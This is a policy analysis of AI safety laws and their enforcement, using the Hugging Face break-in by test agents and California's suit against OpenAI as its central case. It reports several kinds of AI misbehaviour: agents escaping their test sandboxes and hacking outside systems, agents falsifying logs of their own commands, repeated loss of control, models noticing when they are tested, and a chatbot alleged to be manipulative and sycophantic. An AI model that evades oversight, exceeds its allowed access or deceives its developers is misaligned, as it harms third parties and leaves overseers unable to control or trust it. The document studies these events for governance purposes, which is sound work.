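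Kaplan also thought that companies could game the measure, and that limiting only pre-training would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can reward unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's automated tests found slightly less misaligned behaviour in its larger models, which fits his view that bigger pre-trained models are not the main danger. But he cautioned that the models had also become better at noticing tests, so the improvement may not be entirely real. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also warned that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and might then make a sudden jump when the limit rose.

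The two scientists disagree less than the headlines suggested. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses the gains from reasoning and is hard to compare across companies. He wanted to combine it with other measurements. Each company tests on its own data, so a loss of 0.7 at OpenAI is not equivalent to a loss of 0.7 at Anthropic. A common limit would need a shared set of test texts, and probably a neutral body to keep them secret so no company could train on them.

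Limits on compute, the amount of calculation used in training, would not solve the problem. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ operations, well below outside estimates. Because better methods can make a model stronger without more compute, one METR employee considered perplexity a much better measure than compute, though perhaps not the right one, according to the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

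Kaplan proposes three measures instead of a single cap: a model's abilities after all its training, whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the figures. His plan is harder to cheat than OpenAI's because a company would have to hold down several numbers at once. But it would be harder to negotiate, since companies would have to agree on every measure and on what to do when the measures conflict.

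A better measure or a lower limit would not help if nobody checked compliance. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* observes that OpenAI's proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to verify it or specify what happens if a company crosses it. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei instead wants a law requiring outside testing and a waiting period before a company uses a much more capable model to develop its successor.

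Anthropic has postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, and has promised that for 14 days after it trains a new frontier model, it will not use that model to make future models more capable. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, objects that only Anthropic knows the original schedule and that Anthropic decides which research is exempt as safety work. But it argues that Anthropic did delay something, because the company mentioned a delay in the filing for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. Securities law can therefore make a voluntary promise more credible when a company repeats it to investors.

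### Do voluntary codes help or delay the law?

Companies can write a code much faster than a legislature can pass a law. Zuckerberg and other executives agreed on the accord within about a week of the state dinner where he first raised the idea. The AI Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Companies also know things that regulators don't. National Law Review warns that detailed rules on every safeguard could quickly become obsolete.

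A promise can spread between companies through competition for staff. Amodei describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies often then become interested in the same practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but suspects some recruits exaggerate to fit in. He also thinks the standard Anthropic is spreading is far too low.

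Voluntary codes can serve as drafts for laws. Companies were writing safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required large developers to publish and follow them. The accord's signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Kumari reports in *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* that Pachocki has said frameworks like OpenAI's may eventually have to become mandatory standards.

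The opposing argument is that a code can make a law seem unnecessary. Trump, who had resisted calls for new AI safety rules, said when he signed the accord that AI companies should police themselves. It is hard to prove that the accord delayed a law, because nobody can know what Congress would have done without it. A later law could also inherit the weaknesses of a code. If Congress copied the accord word for word, the law would require companies to hire an auditor but set no standard for the audit.

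Competition is a more direct reason to doubt that voluntary limits will last. OpenAI said that its September pause hurt it competitively and that it could not know whether rivals were being as careful. A few days after the proposal, Brockman told staff that revenue would be the company's guiding star, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Infobae. The proposal may still be sincere, but a promise with no penalty for breaking it is least reliable when keeping it hurts the company.

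Some codes are also less voluntary than they look. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this of a separate US scheme for reviewing models before release, arguing that the government has used export controls to punish Anthropic and has pressed other companies to join. Companies under this kind of pressure bear the burden of a law without the protection of a published rule they could challenge in court.

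Finally, rival companies that agree to slow down may be sued for it. On 18 September 2026, six days after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google's AI division called for slower development, four paying subscribers sued the companies, alleging that they had agreed on a slowdown that would hold back improvements to their products. The suit may fail, but the suspicion behind it is reasonable, since companies that slow down together may avoid losing the customers each would lose by slowing down alone. A law that set the same limit for every company would remove most of this legal risk, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with one another.

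## What do laws in force require of AI systems in use?

The main AI laws adopted so far require companies to assess risks, publish documents and report accidents. Only some let an authority take a system off the market, and none limits how capable a model may become.

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest AI law in force. Its rules have taken effect in stages since February 2025, and an amendment of July 2026 postponed a large part of them. Three American states have passed narrower laws for developers of frontier models. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, deal mainly with the content that AI services show to the public.

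### Who must do what

The AI Act has two rows in the table because it regulates both models and uses. Its rules for general-purpose models cover GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, whatever customers do with it. A program that sorts job applications falls under the rules for high-risk uses, even if the model inside it is small. The high-risk rules bind both the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

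| Law | Who has duties | What they must publish | Duties after release | Which incidents they must report, and how fast | Can a regulator order withdrawal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers in the EU market; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Summary of training content | Systemic-risk models: keep assessing and reducing risks | Systemic-risk models: serious incidents, "without undue delay" | Yes |
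| EU AI Act, high-risk uses (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Providers and deployers of AI for listed uses or in regulated products; no compute threshold | Entry in an EU database for most listed uses | Monitoring plan; data collection for the system's lifetime | Serious incidents: 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the widest or most disruptive | Yes |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; transparency report for each new model | Yearly review of the framework | Critical safety incidents: 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No express power |
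| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | Yearly review of the framework | Critical safety incidents: 72 hours | No express power |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | As in California | Transparency report; framework and audit findings from 2028 | Yearly review of the framework and outside audit, from 2028 | Critical safety incidents: 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No express power |
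| China's Interim Measures | Anyone offering generative AI to the public in China; no compute threshold | Intended users and purposes of the service | Remove illegal content, retrain the model, act against users who break the law | Illegal content and illegal use; no fixed deadline | Yes, by suspending the service |

American laws leave many safety decisions to the developer. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to describe how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it protects unreleased model weights and how it responds to incidents. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards and must then follow what it wrote, even if its commitments are weak. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's and California's required frameworks and transparency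 reports as identical. New York also has a new oversight office that can adopt further rules.

Illinois is the only one of the three to require an outside audit. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, must see the unredacted documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. If a developer had followed a weak framework, the auditor would still have to report that it complied.

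### Which models count

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning a danger that could spread across the EU market, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also classify models below the EU threshold as posing systemic risk. According to the Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of systemic-risk models must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents.

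The three states set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois text counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so a developer can't stay under the threshold by moving computation from pre-training to those stages.

The limit may still be too high. Faisal reported Kaplan as saying that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. If Anthropic counts operations as the statutes do, those models are not "frontier models" under the laws of California, New York or Illinois, even though Anthropic's models are among the most capable in the world. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained a single model above the limit, but it would not have to publish transparency reports for the models below it or report incidents that involved only those models.

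The requirements also depend on revenue. A frontier model developer with less than $500 million in revenue must report incidents and publish basic facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. Only developers with more revenue must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore release a very capable model without publishing anything about its dangers.

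China has no compute threshold, so a small company's chatbot comes under the Interim Measures if the public in China can use it. A service that could influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. None of the American laws requires a developer to pass an official assessment before release.

### Which incidents companies must report, and how fast

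The EU's definition of a serious incident is much wider than the American ones. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) lists death, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

The states instead require reports of "critical safety incidents", and there are four kinds:

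- Somebody steals or alters a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. As under SB 53's whistleblower rules, this means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts only outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and only if it shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

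If a chatbot built on a systemic-risk model persuaded a user to take a fatal dose of medicine, EU law would probably require the provider to report the death. The three states would not require a report, because nobody lost control of the model and one death is far below the catastrophic threshold. They also would not require one if thieves copied all of a company's model weights, unless somebody was hurt, even though the thieves could then run the model without safeguards.

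California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law. California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident puts lives in imminent danger.

When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how many hours it allows. In Illinois, it starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A vague worry would not start it, but the developer can't wait until its investigation is finished. To make the deadline workable, the law requires the report to include only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short description, and lets the developer amend it later.

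For general-purpose models, Article 55 of the AI Act requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't specify a number of days. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept fixed deadlines, but those that don't can argue about what counts as undue delay.

The public may learn little from incident reports. Illinois exempts them from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised, combined information, starting in 2029. But it lets members of the public report incidents, which could help when a victim notices a problem before the developer does.

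A federal rule could eventually replace parts of the state laws. All three states let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard for incident reporting. Illinois will accept one only if it also requires comparable risk assessments and outside audits, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### Monitoring high-risk systems after release

The EU has the most detailed rules on monitoring, but they don't apply yet. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, postponed the rules for listed uses such as hiring, education and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. The amendment cites late technical standards and unprepared national authorities as the reasons for the delay. It did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models.

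The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* gives the example of a bank that uses a program to screen CVs. Before release, the developer would have to write a monitoring plan as part of the technical file that regulators can inspect. After release, the developer would have to collect and analyse data on the program's performance for as long as it is on the market or in use. The bank would have to follow the developer's instructions, keep the program's automatic logs for at least six months, and tell the developer about any risk it noticed.

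If the data showed that the program had begun to reject older applicants much more often than it did in tests, the developer would have to correct, disable or withdraw it. Such discrimination might also breach EU rules on fundamental rights, in which case the developer would have to report a serious incident as soon as it established a likely link to the program, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the problem. The report would normally go to the Commission's AI Office if the developer had also made the underlying general-purpose model, and otherwise to a national regulator.

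This scheme could catch problems that tests before release would miss, since applicants and job markets change. But a developer can analyse only the data it receives, and a bank has little reason to volunteer evidence that its hiring may be unlawful. The original Act also required the Commission to set a binding template for monitoring plans, but the amendment replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. This will let companies fit the plan to their product, though regulators will find it harder to compare plans.

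These rules may never apply to older systems. A system already on the market when they take effect is covered only if its design later changes significantly. Selling one unit before then exempts later copies of the same design, so a company could launch a hiring program in November 2027 and sell it for years without a monitoring plan. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

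Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned companies from offering AI systems in its market if the systems are meant to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers systems for which such material is a foreseeable result that reasonable safeguards do not prevent. After release, the safeguards must also correct misuse that the provider observes or that others report.

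### Who can order a system withdrawn?

The Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. National regulators will have a similar power over high-risk systems, as will the AI Office when the same company built both the system and its underlying model. Chinese authorities can order a service to suspend operations if its provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

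The American laws contain nothing comparable. Illinois comes closest, because from 2027 a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers ownership and contact details but not whether the model is safe. A company with up-to-date paperwork could therefore keep running a dangerous model unless the state used other laws to stop it.

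### Models that never leave the company

The American laws are clearer than the AI Act about models that a company uses only in-house. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use. Large developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. Illinois has adopted both rules. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers developing a model as well as using it, so it can include a dangerous test. But developers must issue a transparency report only when they make a model available to third parties, so the public may never hear of a model that stays in-house.

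The AI Act does not explicitly mention internal use, and Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out arguments for and against including it. The Act applies to anyone who puts an AI system into service in the EU, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If this covers internal use, an American company would come under the Act once its staff in Dublin began working with an unreleased system. Pistillo also considers whether the Act applies because the staff using a system are in the EU, or because people in the EU use its output.

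These arguments are stronger for systems than for models, because the duties on systemic risk apply to providers who place a general-purpose model on the market, while the wording about own use concerns systems. A recital, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, partly closes this gap by treating a model as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and sells that system or puts it into service. But the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose unreleased model wrote the code for its public products would have trouble showing that this use was not essential to them.

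The Act exempts AI built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The preamble explains that the Act should respect the freedom of science and not hold back innovation.

Pistillo reconciles these rules by distinguishing between use and earlier testing. The Act applies once staff start using a system, unless the system exists solely for scientific research. Testing before that point is exempt. A coding assistant that also helped the legal department would be covered, while a hacking test on a new model would not. This is a sensible reading of the text, but it exempts some of the riskiest work, such as tests with the safeguards off.

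*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applied to the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents. The German technology site Hardwareluxx reports in *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* that experts generally think it didn't, because the models were being tested before release. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

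The official's view makes sense as policy, because the exemption rests on the assumption that a test stays in the laboratory, but the Act's wording gives it less support. The Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data on a system's intended purpose, and OpenAI had not planned a trial on Hugging Face's servers. A stronger argument comes from the European Commission's *Recital 115*, under which a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Much of a model's development happens before release, so the word "development" would mean little if the exemption removed all of it. But a recital can only help to interpret the Act and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. The EU's lawmakers left both research exemptions unchanged in the amendment they signed on 8 July, just before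 the attack on Hugging Face.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each law

What the AI Act required may depend on which model an agent was running. Most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model, so the research exemption probably covers them unless the Commission official's argument succeeds. But about 35 agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and the exemption covers only testing before a model reaches the market. Assuming OpenAI sold Sol in the EU and the model met the systemic-risk test, OpenAI had to keep assessing the model's risks and report any serious incident it caused.

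OpenAI could still dispute that the incident was serious. The agents copied four private code repositories, and Hugging Face found no effect on the models and datasets that its customers use, according to Hardwareluxx. Nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed, so the best arguments that the incident was serious would rest on serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI did have to report the break-in, but that future incidents may fall outside the duty. Officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic both briefed the Commission before their incidents became public, according to The Indian Express (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The duty to report already applied in July, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August.

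California's law was also in force, and it clearly covers in-house testing. The break-in fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so it would count as a critical safety incident only under the rule on deception. The agents had falsified some records of their own commands. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, so the deception probably fell outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". It is harder to say whether the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, since the falsified records looked like small trials. The incident would also count only if the research model's training had used more than 10²⁶ operations.

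If OpenAI had discovered a reportable incident on 20 July, when it found that its agents were connected to the attack, its report to California would have been due by 4 August. Under the 72-hour rule in Illinois or New York, the report would have been due by 23 July. But OpenAI may have learned of the falsified records after 20 July, and the period for reporting deception would have started only then. The alarm on 27 June would probably not have started the reporting period in any state, because staff had not yet seen evidence of a catastrophic risk.

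OpenAI's other duties in California applied whether or not the incident was reportable. OpenAI had to explain in its framework how it managed catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model would get around oversight, and follow that framework. If OpenAI had promised there to isolate hacking tests, the leak could be a violation even though the harm was small, but if it had promised only to assess the risk, it may have complied. The same duty starts in Illinois in 2028.

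China's Interim Measures would not have applied, because they exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. They therefore exclude in-house tests more clearly than the AI Act does.

A power to withdraw a model would have helped little in this case, because the research model was never on the market. A regulator would have needed the power to stop a test, which none of the five laws expressly grants for a frontier model in its developer's own laboratory. These laws also require reports to governments, and none of them would have required OpenAI to warn Hugging Face. Other laws, such as those on data breaches, can require companies to notify people whose data has leaked.

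## How are AI safety laws enforced?

Enforcement usually begins with a report from the company that made the mistake, because it often has the only records of what happened. Sometimes a worker or a victim reports the incident instead. An authority then asks for documents and may examine the model. It can end the case with an order, a fine or a ban on selling the product. In the European Union, the European Commission can take all of these steps itself against the provider of a general-purpose model. In California, New York and Illinois, a state office collects reports, and the attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, generally has to persuade a court to impose a penalty.

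### Who holds which power

The EU column describes the powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026. National regulators will enforce most of the rules on high-risk uses once those rules apply.

| Step | EU, general-purpose models | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receive incident reports | The Commission's AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new office in the state's financial regulator | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
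| Demand documents | Commission | Attorney general | DIGIT and attorney general | Attorney general |
| Examine the model | Commission, or experts it appoints | No express power | New state research centre | No express power; outside audit of the company from 2028 |
| Order a correction | Commission | Court | Court | Court |
| Impose a fine | Commission | Court | Court, for most breaches | Court, for most breaches |
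| Restrict or withdraw a model | Commission | No express power | No express power | No express power |

New York, like Illinois, will accept incident reports from the public. In the EU, a panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a dangerous model.

The Commission can require a provider to hand over its technical files and test results, and can fine it for refusing or for giving wrong answers. An American state attorney general can issue a subpoena, but if the company sends back very little, the state has to ask a judge to make it send more.

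If documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can test the model. It can demand access through the API that customers use, or deeper access that includes the source code. California and Illinois gave their regulators no equivalent power. New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, to evaluate advanced systems and help review companies' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

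The Commission can then order the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The provider can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Providers can also challenge fines in the EU's courts. In New York, amendments signed in March 2026 gave the state's financial regulator broad authority to write and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The news site PYMNTS expects heavy document reviews and possibly consent orders, in which a company agrees to change how it operates.

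Some of these offices have only just begun to hire. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, announced DIGIT's first full-time employee, a deputy director, in September 2026, although other staff of the financial regulator were already working on the law (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*). New York's attorney general created a separate AI unit in November (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). California's attorney general planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). The AI Office can call on its scientific panel, whose members include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

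A regulator's staffing matters because a single incident can produce more evidence than lawyers can read. The three outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had to use one of OpenAI's own models to get through the transcripts. A regulator doing the same would need engineers who could tell when the model's summary was wrong. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could share confidential reports through a platform financial regulators already use, which would let a small office learn from incidents reported elsewhere.

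### What a fine would cost

Suppose that a company with a turnover of $50 billion a year breaks each law once.

| Law | Maximum penalty | Share of turnover | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | 3% | 11 days |
| California SB 53 | $1 million | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.002% | 10.5 minutes |
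| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million | 0.006% | 32 minutes |

The EU maximum is 1,500 times the penalty for a first violation in any of the three states. New York originally planned penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*, but even $30 million is only 0.06% of this company's turnover.

The gap may be smaller in practice, because the Commission can fine a company less than the maximum and a state can sue over several violations at once. The EU's maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so smaller companies can be fined a larger share of their turnover. A start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it. Illinois, by contrast, requires frontier developers with less than $500 million in revenue to report incidents, but its civil penalties apply only to larger developers.

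Losing access to a market can cost more than a fine. If the company earned a fifth of its $50 billion in the EU, a ban on selling there would cost it about $27 million a day in revenue, which would add up to the maximum fine after 55 days. But a ban would hurt European customers who depended on the product, so the Commission would probably impose one only for a serious danger.

A company deciding whether to obey also has to consider its chance of being caught. Suppose it could save $30 million by skipping a safeguard that the law requires, and has a 1% chance of detection. With the EU maximum of $1.5 billion, the expected fine is $15 million, so the company would save money on average by skipping the safeguard. Doubling either the chance of detection or the fine would raise the expected fine to $30 million. With a state penalty of $1 million, the company would save money even if it were caught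 every time. American states would therefore need larger penalties as well as better detection, unless bad publicity and lawsuits provided enough additional deterrence.

Detection is poor. California's lawyers say OpenAI admitted to them that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during tests, but had told the public about only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If so, anyone who relied on the company's public statements would have missed about two-thirds of the incidents. This does not prove that OpenAI broke a reporting law, because many of the incidents may have been too minor to require a report.

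Another weakness of relying on companies' own reports is that other companies may disclose less after seeing OpenAI's admission become one of the main points in the case against it. To prevent this, lawmakers could punish companies more heavily for hiding an incident than for the incident itself, but Illinois set the same maximum penalty for hiding an incident as for breaking a safety framework.

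### California's suit against OpenAI

The first big test of enforcement is California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). California served a subpoena on 30 September. The state says OpenAI answered with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. On 16 November, the state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco.

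The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two general laws that long predate modern AI. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and California argues that OpenAI violated it by misleading people about the safety of its tests and breaking its internal policies. California also claims public nuisance, which is conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. With these laws, the state doesn't have to prove that the break-in was a "critical safety incident" under SB 53, which would be difficult because the harm was far below that law's threshold.

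The claim about misleading statements looks easier to prove, because a court can compare OpenAI's statements about its sealed test environments and constant monitoring with its logs. The nuisance claim is harder, because the state must show harm or danger to a considerable number of people, and the intruders at Hugging Face reached only five customer datasets. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that California therefore points to other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June. The state argues that the danger to businesses and public institutions outweighs the social value of unsafe testing.

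OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, complained that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem that all the major AI companies have found in their own work, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). That may be true, but a problem can be unlawful even if every company has it. OpenAI also says that it has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general. The two sides may disagree about basic facts. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to accounts published over the summer, OpenAI's own alert on 19 July came first, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face.

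California wants $2,500 from each of the two defendants for each violation, so the total would depend on what the court counted as a violation. If it counted 80 losses of control, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, and there were 100,000 of them, the total would be $500 million. The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained unlawfully and give up any resulting profits.

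California's most important request is probably for a court order to end the alleged practices. A judge who agreed could set conditions on how OpenAI runs its tests, a power the AI safety laws do not expressly give regulators. A suit like this can take years, so any order might come late. As of the latest reports, no court had ruled on either claim. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the attorney general's office was still asking people with relevant information to come forward.

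Other states have also used general laws. On 14 October, eight attorneys general each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that endangered children and other vulnerable users, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

A company can challenge an AI law in court. xAI sued over a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and asked the court to suspend the law during the case. In March 2026 the judge refused because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win, but its challenge could continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

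### The European Commission's inquiries

The Commission is still collecting information. In October, on the advice of its scientific panel, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety measures, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. It sent each company two requests in total and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. The Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European organisations, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments since.

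On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

The companies can argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests of unreleased models. The sources told Bloomberg that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Commission could then base its case on how well each company assessed its models' dangers, even if a break-in was not a "serious incident" that the company had to report.

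OpenAI could also object to a fine for what happened in July, because its agents lost access to Hugging Face on 13 July and the Commission's enforcement powers began only on 2 August. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that a company's risk assessments were still inadequate after that date.

In three of the cases Anthropic disclosed, its testing partner, Irregular, had set up an environment wrongly and left the model with real internet access. The Act requires the model's provider to assess and reduce risks, so Anthropic probably can't pass that duty to a contractor, though it could argue that the contractor's mistake was hard to foresee.

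If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine either company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. A fine would probably draw a reaction from the US government, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

### Audits that the law requires

An outside audit could find problems that a company would not report. Illinois will require one every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from asking companies to document their safety processes to asking them to show that the processes work. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, has a similar audit requirement.

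The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Illinois did not specify what these standards are for AI, and it created no body to license or inspect the auditors.

An auditor who hopes to keep the contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditing has the same problem, and Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed. Illinois could have reduced the risk by choosing the auditors itself. It already plans to charge large developers fees to cover the cost of running the law, and it could have paid the auditors from those fees.

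The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer may protect its secrets by making the auditor work on the developer's premises and forbidding notes or copies. These limits are understandable for model weights, but they would make it hard to check thousands of test transcripts.

In the report, the auditor has to describe any material departure from the law's requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and say whether the senior staff in charge of safety have real authority. The lead auditor signs the report, and the attorney general can ask to see it. The company can redact trade secrets and security details, so the auditor may know more than the state does.

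If OpenAI ran a similar test in 2028 and had promised in its framework to monitor such tests, an auditor could check the logs to see whether staff had acted on the alarms. But the audit might take place months after the test, so it would be more useful for finding a habit of ignoring alarms than for stopping a particular attack.

Independent evaluators under the EU's Code of Practice examine the abilities and safeguards of a company's model, while an Illinois auditor examines whether the company followed its own rules, so a company could pass one check and fail the other.

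### Suing for damages

Fines go to governments, so people who want compensation have to sue. They can't sue under Illinois's AI law, because it creates no private right of action (an individual's right to sue over a breach). But it leaves other laws in place, so victims can still sue for negligence, which requires proving that the company owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused them harm. Sharma's malpractice proposal would also allow suits against individual engineers.

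Another option is product liability, under which a victim may not have to prove carelessness if the product was defective. Whether a chatbot is a product or a service is unsettled. Two of the ten claims in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI are for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. If Florida established that a chatbot is a product, private victims could use the same argument.

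Causation is often the hardest thing to prove, because a chatbot usually does harm by influencing what someone decides to do. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI and Sam Altman in California state courts, on behalf of teenagers and adults. The groups claim that OpenAI released its GPT-4o model too early, despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic and psychologically manipulative", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025). Some of the claims are for wrongful death, and to win one, a family would have to show that the model's replies were a substantial cause of the death. OpenAI could point to an existing illness, other pressures in the person's life, or replies that urged them to get help. Even complete chat logs can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

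A suit by the Canadian province of British Columbia involves a longer chain of events. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the province claims that OpenAI failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a mass school shooting. Even if OpenAI should have reported the activity, the province would probably have to show that the police would have acted on a report in time and that this would have prevented the shooting.

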